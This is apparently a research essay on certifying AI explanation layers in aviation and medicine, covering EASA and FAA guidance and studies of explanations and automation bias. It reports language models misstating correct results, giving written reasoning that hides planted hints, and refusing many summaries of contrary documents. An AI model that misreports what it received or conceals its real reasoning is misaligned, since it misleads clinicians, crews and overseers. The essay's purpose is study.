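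EASA therefore also assigns an assurance level according to the damage a failure could cause. Given the initial ban on levels A and B, EASA would not accept a learned component to write an explanation that could have hazardous or catastrophic effects if it were misleading. A manufacturer could try to reach level C by arguing that the crew would notice the error, which would make the crew a credited human check. Boeing's assumptions about MCAS show how badly such an argument can go wrong. In its conference paper, EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations.

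Issue 03 also proposes allowing a one-step reduction in the assurance level of an AI system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures or take the level below a set floor, and an EASA board would judge each case. A reduction makes sense for a system that prevents many more accidents than it could cause, but an explanation layer might help a little on thousands of routine flights and mislead a crew in one emergency. The board would need separate evidence about emergencies, because an average over all flights would not show how the layer performs in them.

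### What crews and controllers should be told

EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information", with suitable detail and timing, about how an AI application produces its results. It distinguishes *operational explainability*, for the pilots and controllers who use the system, from *development explainability*, for engineers, certifiers and investigators.

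An investigator may want every input from the last ten minutes, the model's version number and the strength of each factor in its output, but a pilot in an emergency could use little of that. EASA also wants systems to record data for monitoring and accident investigation, so a system can give the crew a one-line explanation and store the full account in the recorder.

Issue 02 of the concept paper, from March 2024, also includes objectives for manufacturers to make sure that explanations are valid and that users learn when the system is operating in unsafe conditions. The second objective could have helped the crew of Air France 447, when invalid data silenced the stall warning.

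These objectives go further than the existing US alerting rules, which do not clearly require an alert to name a cause, but they could still permit a very short explanation. A manufacturer could argue that, under EASA's wording, the right time to explain a collision-avoidance command is after landing.

### When one component explains another

Issue 02 mentioned language models and hybrid AI, which combines learned models with explicit rules or knowledge, but EASA left both to later editions. Issue 03 covers both. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, Issue 03 would allow off-the-shelf language models, under strict limits on criticality and with careful evaluation of their performance.

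The first NPA is narrower, covering data-driven AI according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). Issue 02 had grouped language models with hybrid AI, so meeting the NPA may not be enough for a manufacturer using a language model.

EASA's definition of explainability also fits language models awkwardly, because it concerns how an AI application produces its own results. Suppose an ordinary flight computer rejects an airport and a language model generates an explanation for the crew. The model's result is the explanation, so the definition, read literally, covers how the model came to write it. Pilots need to know whether the explanation matches the flight computer's calculation, not how the model wrote it, and the definition doesn't mention this relationship.

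A manufacturer could close the gap by writing a requirement into the model's intended function, for example that every number and reason in the text must appear in the flight computer's decision record. The normal testing and monitoring would then cover that requirement. But this relies on the manufacturer to write it, so a separate objective for faithful explanations would be safer.

The same problem arises when both components are learned. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) describes a decision aid for en-route traffic with an added layer that explains its output to controllers. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention rule extraction as one technique for such explanations, which finds a set of simple rules that imitate a neural network.

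Suppose the extracted rules choose the same action as the network in 98% of situations. In the other 2%, the rules would support a different action from the one on the controller's screen. A controller who received 40 suggestions per shift would see almost one such case each shift on average, probably in unusual traffic, where simple rules fit worst. Even when the rules and the network choose the same action, they may base it on different factors.

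### A cockpit aid for difficult decisions

FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system from the company Kairós Aeroespacial, was a finalist in an aviation AI competition at an EASA conference in Cologne in September 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* describes it as an aid that helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. FORDEC is an existing method for cockpit decisions: facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check. It is unclear from AVweb's description whether the system uses a language model.

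In a hypothetical emergency, an airliner has lost some of its braking and needs 2,100 metres of runway. The nearest airport has 1,900 metres, and another 15 minutes further away has 3,000. An aid that recommended the second airport would be at level 1B. If it also entered the new route by itself, it would be at level 2.

The table applies EASA's objectives to this recommendation. The evidence in the last column is a suggestion, not EASA's wording.

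| Objective | What the crew might see | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant and understandable | "Nearest runway 200 m too short" | Pilots in a simulator can explain why the aid rejected the airport |
| Suitable detail | One line, with wind and braking figures on request | Crews can find a figure they doubt within a set time |
| Suitable timing | The comparison appears once the aircraft is under control | Simulator runs with several alarms at once |
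| Valid | A reason that really affected the recommendation | Tests that lengthen the runway to 2,200 m and check that the reason disappears |
| Warning outside limits | "Landing distance not available for this combination of failures" | Tests with failures outside the operational design domain |

A more detailed explanation takes longer to read, which can make it harder for the crew to act in time. At 420 knots, an aircraft travels 14 nautical miles during two minutes of reading, perhaps away from the runway the crew needs.

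The assurance level depends on what happens if the aid wrongly accepts the short runway. The aircraft could run off the end, which might kill people. Crews normally calculate the landing distance separately, which could justify a lower level. But the second calculation adds no protection if both use the same wrong runway length or if the pilots copy their figures from the aid.

Kairós says that "the pilot remains the decision-maker" and that the crew will be able to trace the system's reasoning. Leaving the decision to the pilot sensibly limits what the machine may do but gives little protection against a wrong explanation. A pilot who is wrongly told that the short runway is long enough can still choose to land there.

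To meet the validity objective, Kairós would need more than a readable chain of reasons. It could link each figure to its source and run many tests like the one with the lengthened runway.

### Language models on the ground

Some aviation companies are starting with work where people have more time to check the output. Airbus signed an agreement with the French AI company Mistral in May 2026, and Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* names documentation as one of the first two uses. Lufthansa Group discussed a language-model assistant for troubleshooting at an earlier event that EASA reported on.

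EASA's conference paper suggests that an AI tool used by an approved organisation may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Otherwise, if people rely on the output in safety-related work, the developer should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

Suppose an AI maintenance assistant tells a technician to tighten a bolt to 45 newton metres. If the technician looks up the figure in the approved manual each time, the assistant may save time without needing qualification. If the technician only reads the assistant's summary of the manual, the check is not independent. After a few hundred correct answers, many technicians would probably stop opening the manual, so an airline would need some way to confirm that they were still checking it.

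### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA has no equivalent detailed AI rules, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. In its 2024 roadmap, the agency favours using existing processes and starting with low-risk projects. Like EASA, it wants to begin with models that stop learning before they enter service. Where existing rules don't fit, the FAA and the manufacturer agree on the evidence for that particular project in a document called an issue paper.

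Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, used this process for a neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The network replaces a slower conventional algorithm and is at level D, since a poor recommendation should cause a minor problem at worst. Collins could compare the network's output with the algorithm's in as many cases as it liked, whereas a generated explanation has no such reference answer.

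The FAA has also told industry which properties of a trained model it wants measured, including expected error and sensitivity (how much the output changes when an input changes slightly). Sensitivity is easy to measure when the output is a number, such as an altitude or the temperature target in the control-system example, but not when it is a sentence.

EUROCAE and SAE, an American engineering standards body, are writing a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, that could bring the two approaches together. Its first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the working group has not agreed on how to assure learned components at levels A and B. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected publication in mid-2026, but ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a set of workshop slides from June, puts it at the end of the year.

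The FAA worries that the standard focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on testing the finished product. This concern is well founded for explanation layers, because even perfect training records cannot establish that a particular explanation matches the calculation it describes. But tests will miss emergencies that nobody thought to include, so regulators need evidence from both development and testing.

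EASA's timetable is also uncertain. Comments on the NPA closed in March 2026, and by September the agency had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* that the two agencies will hold regular leadership reviews of certification and flight-deck automation. Until they accept a common standard, a company that wants to sell the same cockpit aid in Europe and the United States may have to prove twice that the aid is safe.

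## What language models change when they restate a correct result

EASA's definition of explainability doesn't cover whether a generated explanation matches the calculation it describes. Experiments now give some idea of how often language models produce explanations that don't match. In the cases in this section, the model only has to report what it receives, so any change in meaning is an error.

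Suppose the painkiller pump passes its decision record to a language model, which writes a sentence for the nurse. The record is correct, but the sentence could go wrong in six main ways:

| Error | Record | Restatement |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or unit | 1.0 mg per hour | "1.0 mg per minute" |
| Reversed direction | Reduced from 1.2 | "Increased to 1.2" |
| Dropped condition | Limited to 1.0 until the next kidney test | "Limited to 1.0" |
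| Raised certainty | Kidney function possibly reduced | "The patient has kidney failure" |
| Invented cause | Reduced because of kidney function | "Reduced because the line is partly blocked" |
| Outdated value | 0.8 since 14:00 | "Now running at 1.0" |

The outdated value is a special case because the sentence may have been right when the model wrote it. If so, the fault lies with the software that kept displaying it. The experiments below don't measure this error because they give the model one fixed input at a time.

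Other wording changes are harmless. A sensible test, from a prompt for reviewing clinical notes in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), is whether a clinician would get a "meaningfully different understanding" of the patient.

Several of these errors have appeared in hospital records. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, a summary described a patient's moderate narrowing of a heart valve as "severe". In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, a model reported a successful stroke procedure as unsuccessful. *Development and expert radiologist validation of a custom pipeline* describes a simplified scan report that misreported thickening after surgery as a recurrence of cancer.

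### Explanations written from attribution scores

In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) report the experiment closest to a real explanation layer. They trained conventional machine-learning models to predict bad credit risk, staff turnover, failure at school and failure in a law exam. For 100 unfavourable decisions of each kind, they calculated SHAP scores, which show how much each input moved a prediction up or down. In an invented example, an average risk of 50% might become 70% because the length of the loan added 14 points, a low bank balance added 10 and a good credit history subtracted 4.

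Five language models then each received the person's details, the decision threshold and the three inputs with the largest scores, and wrote an explanation for that person. A sixth model extracted the claims from each explanation without seeing the right answers, and the researchers compared the claims with the original data. They checked 100 of the extractions by hand and found six errors, only one of which concerned a direction.

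| Language model | Values correct | Directions correct | Order of importance correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

The models copied numbers fairly well but were more likely to reverse the direction of a factor's effect. Each explanation covered three factors, so even Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed at least one in between 1.4% and 4.2% of its explanations, depending on how often errors fell in the same explanation.

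Of the reversals, 86% presented a factor in the person's favour as a reason for the refusal. Van den Bulck and colleagues call the broader pattern *plausible falsehoods*, statements that sound reasonable but contradict the scores. In the employment data, one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour. GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, with the explanation that more experience is linked to stability and commitment.

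The models do worse than their averages when a correct result is surprising. In the credit data, having no current account, having no known savings and having a credit history labelled "critical" all counted in the applicant's favour. GPT-4o mini never described these effects correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so 80% to 94% of the time, although these are the cases where a reader most needs the explanation.

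Language models also invented reasons when they had none to report. The school model flagged any student with a predicted risk of failing above 10%, so a student could be flagged even though all three leading factors were favourable. An accurate explanation would have cited the low threshold. Two of the language models instead described strengths as weaknesses, telling students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past".

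A true sentence can also leave less room for other information. In its law school explanations, which had a 250-word limit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes added a note that race and gender had played no part. Explanations with this note included 10.7% of the less important factors, compared with 23.6% in those without it.

A short, carefully restricted prompt doesn't necessarily prevent a model from reversing the direction of a factor. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, gave a small model only the top four factors behind a credit decision, with their directions, and told it not to use numbers. In the case they audited, the model reversed three of the four directions. One case from a weak model can't establish an error rate.

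### Radiology reports in plain language

Many patients can now read their scan reports online, but most can't understand them, so hospitals have a practical reason to want this kind of restatement. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026) tested whether small but important details survive the rewriting. They edited real reports by replacing terms (for example, "mild" with "severe") or deleting whole findings. Six models summarised both the original and the edited version, and GPT-5 judged whether the second summary reflected the edited report. Across the six models, 300 reports, two prompts and five degrees of editing, there were 18,000 comparisons.

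When the researchers replaced terms in the reports, GPT-5-mini preserved the unaltered facts in about 85% of its summaries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 70% to 76%, depending on the prompt, and two small open models did so in fewer than half. GPT-5-mini missed 8% of the changes to disease names, but 24% of those to anatomical terms, 22% to the degree of certainty and 21% to descriptions such as "substantial". It missed changes to the word "suspicious" 52% of the time. GPT-5 was the judge, and a change counted as missed if GPT-5 failed to list it, so these figures probably include some of its mistakes. Some of the edited reports were also medically odd, which is rare in real reports.

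Between 28% and 30% of GPT-5-mini's summaries added something that was not in the report. Of 100 such additions that the researchers classified by hand, 45 were recommendations for follow-up, 15 were extra reasoning, and 2 were invented diseases. Advice to see a doctor may do little harm in a letter to a patient, but an unsupported recommendation could be the most dangerous error in an explanation layer that nurses use to decide what to do next.

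The rate of additions is uncertain, however, because people evidently differ a lot over what counts as one. When two radiologists rated 105 summaries for additions, their agreement score was 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and two people flagging summaries at random, equally often, would score about 0.5. At least two of the three raters (the radiologists and GPT-5) flagged 66 of the 105 summaries, a much higher share than in the main test.

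Other studies report much lower rates. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) combined 38 studies covering 12,922 simplified reports. In the 13 studies whose error data could be pooled, 7.2% of reports contained at least one error. Two studies that counted clinically significant errors found them in 0.9% of reports. The reports were unedited, and many of the raters were looking for medically important mistakes. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for such research, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for published rates of invented content in medical summaries, so a single figure means little without a definition of what was counted.

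Error rates have fallen as models have improved. In the studies that Alabed and colleagues combined, clinicians rated the accuracy of GPT-3.5's rewrites at 4.09 out of 5 and GPT-4's at 4.77. In the SHAP experiment, GPT-4o mini got 71% of directions correct and GPT-4.1 got 94%. But the Mistral Large version in that test did worse than GPT-4.1 despite coming out later, so newer models are not always more accurate. These experiments don't cover the strongest models now available, which probably make fewer errors of this kind.

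Restricting the model's output also helps. In *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (2026), a model only had to transfer findings from reports into templates. Reviewers found unsupported content in 5 of 513 X-ray reports (1.0%) and 6 of 407 CT reports (1.5%). Incomplete transcription was the main problem among the worst outputs, so omissions seem to be the larger remaining risk.

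### Claims that grow in the retelling

A language model summarizing research can broaden a conclusion without getting any fact obviously wrong. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three kinds of broadening: dropping a quantity or a limit on who was studied, changing a result from past to present tense, and turning a finding into a recommendation.

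In one trial, a weekly dose of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, some of whom were taking other drugs. A model's summary called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease, but omitted the doses, the placebo comparison and the 26-week duration.

The table gives the number of texts with at least one broad claim, out of 100 medical abstracts and their summaries.

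| Text | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made three of these four models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why, but they compare it to how people tend to think of a pink elephant when told not to. Newer models also tended to do worse than older ones. Peters and Chin-Yee think this may be because training rewards confident answers that seem useful to many people.

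The standard is strict, since "the drug lowered blood sugar" and "the drug lowers blood sugar" often mean much the same to a reader. But it is reasonable for explaining a single decision. If the pump limited one patient's dose because of today's kidney result, restating that as "patients with weak kidneys get 1.0 mg per hour" creates a new, false rule that a nurse might apply to another patient.

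These models date from March 2025 or earlier, but the problem persists. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), an annotator scored 51 pairs of clinical trial summaries from three models and found untraceable claims, imprecise numbers and some slant towards favourable results. One annotator's scores are weak evidence of how common these errors are.

### Results that look wrong to the model

Stronger models do better in the SHAP experiment, but they often do worse in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed only in the central claim. One version agreed with what models learn in training, and the other contradicted it. They asked 22 model versions to summarize the documents, and another model judged whether each summary reported the claim as written. A summary still counted as faithful if it added a clearly separate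 disclaimer.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported about 99% of the agreeable claims faithfully but only 66.7% of the contrary ones. The gap was 7 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 26 points for Llama 3.1 70B. Larger models presumably detect the conflict more reliably, and developers have trained them more heavily to avoid passing on harmful claims.

Many of the contrary claims were false, while the results discussed here are correct, but a language model can't always tell a false claim from a true one that looks wrong. When Zahraei and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason before summarising, it faithfully reported only 42.4% of even the agreeable claims, often treating the document as fiction or a thought experiment. A correct but unusually high dose of a strong painkiller, for a patient used to the drug, might well provoke a similar response.

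The kind of failure matters as much as the rate, because a refusal leaves the nurse missing information and a silent reversal misleads the nurse. On safety-related topics, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to summarise 46.6% of the contrary documents and silently reversed the claim in 1.3%. One version of Tulu 3, an open model, silently reversed the claim in 46.9%.

### Reconstructing a reason

An explainer that did not make the decision has access to the reason only through its input. Suppose the pump's software has two rules that can reduce the rate to 1.0 mg per hour, one for weak kidneys and one for patients over 80. An 85-year-old with weak kidneys is getting 1.0 mg per hour. If the language model receives only the patient's details and the final rate, either rule could explain the rate, and no model, however capable, could determine which one the software applied.

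If the decision record doesn't name the rule behind a dose reduction, a language model asked to explain the reduction will still give a reason. If kidney function accounts for 90% of these reductions, a model that always cites kidney function is right nine times out of ten, and its wrong explanations read as well as its correct ones. Naming the rule in the record removes the need to guess, though the model can still misreport it.

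A learned computation may have no such rule to record. SHAP scores describe how its output responds to its inputs, and Pratama and Tseng call such scores "evidence about a model, not a transcript of it". They applied SHAP and another common method, LIME, to the same credit model. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important factors but did not reliably rank them in the same order. Applicants were also split almost evenly on whether income counted for or against them, so a language model that relied on the common-sense view of income would be wrong nearly half the time. Even a perfect restatement would repeat any errors in the scores.

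A model that explains its own answer differs from a separate explainer because it did the computation itself, but its account can still be unfaithful. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models followed a hint planted in the question and didn't mention it in their written reasoning. It also cites work from 2026 on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. Written reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which models trained to reason were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though the study tried only one type of hint. *Position* (2026) describes testing such reasoning by changing the factor presented as decisive, much as developers could test the stated reasons of clinical software. Such research is of limited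 use for a separate explainer, whose reasoning shows at most how it wrote the sentence and may not show even that. In the experiment by Zahraei and colleagues, GPT-4o's reasoning typically gave no sign that the model was about to change the source's claim.

### Why readers miss these errors

A faulty template often produces visible errors, such as a missing unit or half a word, but a language model's wrong sentences usually have the same grammar, tone and confidence as its correct ones. In Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, Peters said that generalisation "can seem benign, or even helpful" until the reader realises that it has changed the meaning.

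Plausible falsehoods are especially hard to catch because they match what the reader expects. A loan officer who assumes that a "critical" credit history is bad will not question a sentence that gives it as a reason for refusal. The same assumption produces the model's error and keeps the reader from noticing it, so this is in effect a common-cause failure.

Omissions are even harder to notice. In the chart-review study, ten doctors gave 147 sets of comments on generated summaries. Most of the feedback was positive, but when the doctors reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than invented facts.

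A sentence can mislead even when each word in it is defensible. In *Improving patient understanding of oncology imaging*, a radiologist objected to a simplified report that called a haemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels, a "tumour". A patient being treated for cancer could easily conclude that they had a second cancer.

### Different runs and different versions

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and usually picks one at random in proportion. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is:

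adjusted probability ∝ (original probability)^(1/temperature)

Suppose the model gives "reduced" a probability of 95% and "increased" 5%. At a temperature of 1, one explanation in 20 contains the wrong word. At 0.5, the chance drops to about 0.3%, and at 0 the model always picks the more likely word. A tester who generates the sentence once at a temperature of 1 will probably miss an error that the nurse may see.

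Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad claim were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. A low temperature makes a model choose its most likely wording more consistently, but that wording can be wrong. At a temperature of 0, GPT-4o mini reversed the effect of experience 37 times out of 39. Even at 0, tiny rounding differences in a supplier's computers can occasionally change which of two almost equally likely words the model chooses.

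The explanation changes more when the supplier replaces the model. The same decision record could then produce a different sentence the next day, even if the dose calculation is still identical to the version that engineers certified. *Evaluation of ChatGPT-Generated Simplifications of Shoulder MRI Reports* warns that its results may not be reproducible, because they came from a web service whose default settings can change.

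Further training can greatly change how a model restates claims. In one large version of Tulu 3, the share of contrary safety-related claims that the model silently reversed rose from 6.2% to 46.9% after one further training stage on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Commercial models can change in either direction from one version to the next. In the medical abstracts test, the number of summaries with a broad claim rose from 50 with GPT-4 Turbo to 65 with ChatGPT-4o, then fell to 41 with ChatGPT-4.5.

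Test results therefore apply only to the model version, prompt and settings that were tested. If 3,000 error-free samples supported the original explanation layer, a new version needs its own 3,000. A changed prompt also needs new tests. When Zahraei and colleagues added an instruction to stick to the source, most of the models became more faithful, but five of the 15 became less faithful.

A manufacturer can avoid surprise updates by running a fixed copy of an open model on its own computers. This is probably the better choice for a safety-related display, but small models are the easiest to run this way, and the two small models in the SHAP experiment reversed about a quarter of the directions. A fixed copy also keeps its faults until somebody replaces it.

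### People also make mistakes

Nurses and doctors also misstate correct results, so it would be unfair to demand perfection only from language models. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* gives error rates as high as 15% to 20% for radiologists' reports written under heavy workloads in Chinese hospitals. Those errors can include mistakes in reading the scan, so the figure isn't a baseline for restatement. *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* notes that doctors' discharge reports are often incomplete or late.

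The best direct comparison is *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, from a Dutch hospital. Eight clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries, one by a doctor and one by a language model, without knowing which was which. The model's summaries were about as correct as the doctors' and more concise, but less complete. The two clinicians reviewing each pair both trusted the doctor's summary in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%, and they rejected the model's outright in 3.1%.

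Human experts did better than the models in the test of research summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee compared models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that specialists had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The specialists' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain broad claims, but the odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the specialists'. Writers in a university press office might have done worse than the specialists because they have more reason to exaggerate. In *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization*, human-written summaries of conversations with patients were also more correct than generated ones and contained fewer additions.

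A model that matches a careful doctor could be a gain where the alternative is a rushed letter or none. The comparison with a doctor is less relevant to a pump or a cockpit display, where the usual alternative is a fixed message or template that engineers can test in full. Human errors also vary from person to person, so a colleague may notice them, whereas one model can repeat the same error in every hospital that uses it.

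## Do explanations help people catch a wrong answer?

The US exemption for clinical software assumes that a doctor who can see the basis for a recommendation will reject a bad one. Researchers can test this by giving two groups of people wrong advice, one with an explanation and one without, and comparing how often each group rejects it.

The results need careful interpretation because an explanation can improve average accuracy while making people worse at catching errors. Suppose a decision aid is right 90% of the time, and an explanation makes users 10 percentage points more likely to accept its recommendations, right or wrong. In every 100 decisions, they accept nine more right recommendations and one more wrong one, so their accuracy rises by 8 points even though they catch fewer of the aid's mistakes.

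### Heatmaps of the wrong part of the X-ray

In a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They saw two cases without AI predictions and six with them. Three of the six predictions came from models the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.

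About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap, which marks the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows a heatmap from a biased model, with bones highlighted instead of the lungs. In an interview published in The Hospitalist, Jabbour said the team had meant such flaws to be obvious and expected the clinicians to notice them.

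The table shows how accuracy changed from a baseline of 73.0%, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| AI model | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, the heatmaps improved accuracy by 2.3 points (interval −2.7 to 7.2). Heatmaps could therefore recover more than half of the loss or make it slightly worse.

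Nearly 67% of the participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased, according to Healthcare Dive. Only someone who knows this would recognize a heatmap over the bones as a warning. The heatmap also doesn't show whether the patient has pneumonia, so a clinician who spots the problem still has to make the diagnosis unaided.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, describes another experiment in which heatmaps added little to accuracy. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans with 82.5% accuracy unaided, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The increase from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

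### Written reasons

Jabbour's team suggested that text might explain a model better than images. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested written explanations on 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 2026). One group worked alone. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three forms: a largely unexplained answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or an answer with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in.

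Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those working alone (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points higher than those who saw its plain answer (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct GPT-4's errors. But radiologists followed wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time with the reasoning, compared with 25.0% to 30.6% with the plain answer. The gain seems to have come mainly from accepting more correct diagnoses. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, compared with 75%).

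The list of five diagnoses was the worst format for catching errors. Radiologists gave GPT-4's first choice as their own diagnosis in 63.3% to 80.0% of the cases where it was wrong. This is some evidence against the FDA's general preference for options over a single answer. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list may discourage doctors from considering anything not on it. The groups had only 23 to 30 radiologists each, and GPT-4 got different numbers of cases wrong in each format, so the size of the difference between formats is uncertain.

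Citations carry a similar risk. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions, then saw a language model's answers with cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They also judged whether each source supported the model's answer. The table covers cases where the physician was right at first and the model was wrong.

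| Physician's view of the sources | Kept the correct answer | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None supported the model's answer | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 79.2% to 100% |
| At least one supported it | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 17.2% to 52.6% |

The numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign which answers seemed well supported. Physicians who already found a wrong answer persuasive may have judged its sources more favorably. Still, in 15 cases a physician reviewed the stated basis, found it supportive and abandoned a correct answer, contrary to the assumption behind the US exemption.

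Two other experiments found that written explanations increased reliance without helping people reject errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that they corrected fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, but this difference could be due to chance (odds ratio 0.91, 95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.20). In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), reliance on inaccurate predictions rose at least as much as reliance on accurate ones, and average accuracy did not clearly improve.

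People might catch more wrong answers if the explanation also argues against the answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports an experiment in which high-school graduates judged AI answers to science and mathematics problems that were mostly too hard for them. Half of the AI answers were wrong. The paper's accuracy figures imply that people accepted about 53% of the wrong answers with no explanation, 58% with an argument for the answer, and 47% with arguments for and against it. Each group had only 25 people, who judged four wrong answers each, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

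In Palod and colleagues' study, 47.3% of the answers accepted by people who saw no explanation were wrong, the highest share of any group. This conflicts with their claim that one-sided explanations increase false trust, which they measure by that share. When the authoritative computation is almost always right, explanations that argue both sides could backfire by giving people reasons to reject correct results.

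### Doctors and deliberately wrong advice

Doctors who have been warned about language models can still be misled by their errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

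Physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages include the three cases without errors, so if the two groups did equally well on those, the flawed advice lowered scores on the remaining cases by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* notes that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger. The trial measured the harm of wrong advice but did not compare explained with unexplained advice.

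A warning about a specific answer may help more than general training. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such warnings with 72 trained physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations again contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating averaged from three other language models and shown with a traffic light. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

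The warning came from outside the model that gave the advice. But errors that researchers plant may be easier for other models to detect than errors that models make on their own, which several models might share.

### When checking is cheaper than redoing the task

Some experiments find that explanations help people reject wrong answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. With explanations from a language model, people corrected 47.5% of the AI's wrong predictions, up from 27.5%, and their overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%. The AI alone was right 60% of the time, so people with explanations did better than the AI but still missed more than half of its errors.

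To study why this happens, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues ran five experiments with 731 people, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

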